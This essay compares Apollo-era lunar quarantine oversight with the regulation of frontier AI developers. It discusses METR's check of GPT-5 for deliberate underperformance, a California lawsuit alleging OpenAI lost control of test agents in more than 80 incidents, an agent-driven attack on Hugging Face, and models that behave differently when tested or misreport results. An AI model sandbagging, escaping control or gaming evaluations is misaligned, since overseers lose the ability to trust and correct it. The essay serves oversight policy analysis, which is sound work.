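Ordinary testing before a release also relies on trust in what the developer says. In 2025 METR checked GPT-5 for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and part of its confidence came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*. In 1969 the ICBC likewise certified the Houston laboratory partly on NASA's assurance that it had fixed the faults.

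Air crash investigators can use a manufacturer's knowledge without depending on its goodwill. A statute requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate, and the board can issue subpoenas and publish its findings without the airline's consent. Manufacturers supply engineers to help establish the facts, but don't take part in the analysis. The board cannot ground a plane or force anyone to adopt its recommendations, so an AI auditor based on this model would still need another body to stop a developer.

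### What a subpoena can reach

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, did not need OpenAI's consent to investigate it. His office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. METR's terms had barred it from asking whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern. No court has tested the numbers yet, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident.

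OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Its spokesperson also listed the independent reports published since the attack among the steps the company had taken (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The invited investigation is now part of the company's defence, so it matters who set the investigation's questions.

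The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to rights that a community shares. Civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, about what the METR team spent in free credits. A different way of counting could produce a far larger sum, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The request for binding orders is the part that could change OpenAI's conduct, but even if Bonta wins, the orders will come long after the attack.

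### The committee, the officer and the safety team

The safety teams inside AI developers can be compared with the two NASA arrangements. OpenAI is the example here because more is public about its procedures than about those of other developers.

| Part of independence | ICBC (Apollo) | Planetary Protection Officer, since 2021 | OpenAI's safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None of its own. Its members' agencies had quarantine laws of doubtful reach | NASA directives only | Company policy, which state and EU law partly back |
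| Membership and votes | Five of eleven original members worked for NASA. No votes | One official, who advises the safety chief | An advisory group that company leaders appoint |
| Money and staff | No budget. NASA paid for the laboratory | NASA pays for a very small office | The company pays salaries and allots computing power |
| Access to information | A representative on site and some inspections | Can enter workshops and swab spacecraft | Direct access to unreleased models and their internal activity |
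| Power to stop | None formally, but its agencies could object in public | Can object, but not block an exception | Can flag and pause suspect runs. Executives decide on releases, and the board can reverse them |
| Security of office | Members kept their jobs elsewhere, but NASA's Administrator could let the committee lapse | NASA can replace the officer | The company can dismiss them |

Access to information improves from left to right across the table, while protection from dismissal mostly weakens. People close to the work learn more about it but are easier to remove. No column combines good access with strong protection, and the outside checks on AI haven't solved this problem either. OpenAI could not dismiss METR's team, but the team had only six days for its work.

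The AI staff's power to pause a suspect run has no counterpart in the other two columns, but it applies to single runs and does not extend to the decision to release a model.

### What carries over

In all three arrangements the builder pays, knows the most and sets the schedule. The payment is probably the least serious problem, since a law can protect someone the builder pays, as it does with auditors of company accounts. The builder's greater knowledge is harder to deal with. In Apollo the regulators knew more than NASA about germs, but AI has no agency like the Public Health Service with its own expertise in the hazard. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. Government institutes can hire some of them, but conflicts of interest like Paul Christiano's then limit what they can work on.

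Schedule pressure did the most damage in Apollo, since the ICBC chose not to ask for a delay when it still had 100 days left. An AI regulator that first sees a model shortly before its release would face the same pressure with less time.

### A border, a launch date and older laws

The Apollo regulators could stop crews at the border, and NASA took notice in September 1965 when the Public Health Service refused to admit them without quarantine. AI regulators have no comparable checkpoint because a model can leave a building over a network.

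That border was legally doubtful, and it worked mainly because NASA needed the agencies' cooperation. AI companies need things from governments too. When OpenAI wanted to restructure, two state attorneys general won 20 concessions from it. Companies also need access to the European market, and those that want to sell shares to the public must tell investors about the risks. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. Governments can use this leverage, but its timing depends on the company's business and has little to do with when a model becomes dangerous.

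Apollo also had a few missions with known dates, so the ICBC knew years ahead which flight to worry about and could plan its inspections around it. OpenAI's major releases can come a month apart. Between releases, its researchers constantly run experiments, more than any committee could review, and the one that led to the Hugging Face attack involved tens of thousands of agents.

Regulators of AI developers could follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American power reactors to watch how the operators work day by day. This would suit AI better than a hearing before each release. Frequent releases also make it less disruptive to hold one back, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Constant work would keep the regulator's skills fresh, an advantage that a regulator of Martian samples could not count on.

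The third advantage was that the health and agriculture agencies had quarantine laws, budgets and staff before NASA existed, and NASA could not abolish them. The bodies that test AI are only a few years old and have no comparable powers. An agency that has to ask for its authority while the industry is lobbying will probably get less of it.

The older powers fitted badly here too, because nobody had written the quarantine laws with the Moon in mind. Bonta's suit uses laws that don't mention AI, and they may fit better because they are so general. Existing agencies also have old habits, and a financial regulator like New York's will have to learn what a frontier model is. So the earlier agencies mattered mainly because they had outside experts with secure jobs, and a government can create such jobs again if it wants to pay for them.

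### Private rivals and models nobody sells

Probably the best objection to using Apollo as a model is that AI developers are private companies competing with one another. A president could have ordered NASA, a public agency, to wait. Stopping one AI developer lets the others catch up, including Chinese ones that American regulators can't reach.

Rivalry also put pressure on the ICBC, since the deadline that wore it down came from the United States' race to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. But rivalry can also make a company want rules, because a precaution is less of a disadvantage when competitors must take it too. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is consistent with this, although embarrassment over the attack would also explain it. All six companies in the accord accepted the same December deadlines, but the accord has no way to detect violations, which a shared rule needs.

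Because OpenAI is a private company, a state can sue it, fine it and ask a judge to take its profits. In 1969, neither a citizen nor a state had much hope of winning a case against NASA. But NASA's records eventually became public, so Dagomar Degroot could study the laboratory's failures half a century later. OpenAI redacted parts of the METR report to protect its intellectual property, and historians may never see them.

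The most important difference for designing rules is that AI companies use their models before releasing them. Moon rocks could not harm the Earth until they came back, so regulators had one return to guard per mission. A model can cause harm during training or testing, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so a licence for release would come too late to prevent it.

Apollo's regulators faced a version of this problem with the capsule's vent and also failed to solve it. Their experience suggests that checks should start where the hazard first appears. California's law makes a small start with its summaries on internal use, and the accord's planned controls on what models can reach would also apply inside the companies. Anything stronger would require inspectors to be present during development, with access that doesn't depend on an invitation.

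AI regulators have more evidence of danger than the ICBC had. The ICBC had to argue for precautions against lunar germs that might not exist, whereas AI regulators have transcripts, a victim company and a growing list of incidents. They can also measure how often a safeguard fails, which Apollo's planners could not do for an unknown germ.

AI auditors face a difficulty that Apollo's quarantine staff did not, because a capable model might behave differently when it is being tested. This is why METR had to check whether GPT-5 was holding back. The quarantine tests in Houston could miss a lunar germ, but the germ could not have changed its behavior because it was in a test. Investigators who use one model to examine another also have to ask whether the examining model is reliable. Apollo's quarantine offers no guidance on that, because the mice and oysters used in its tests could not misreport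 the results.
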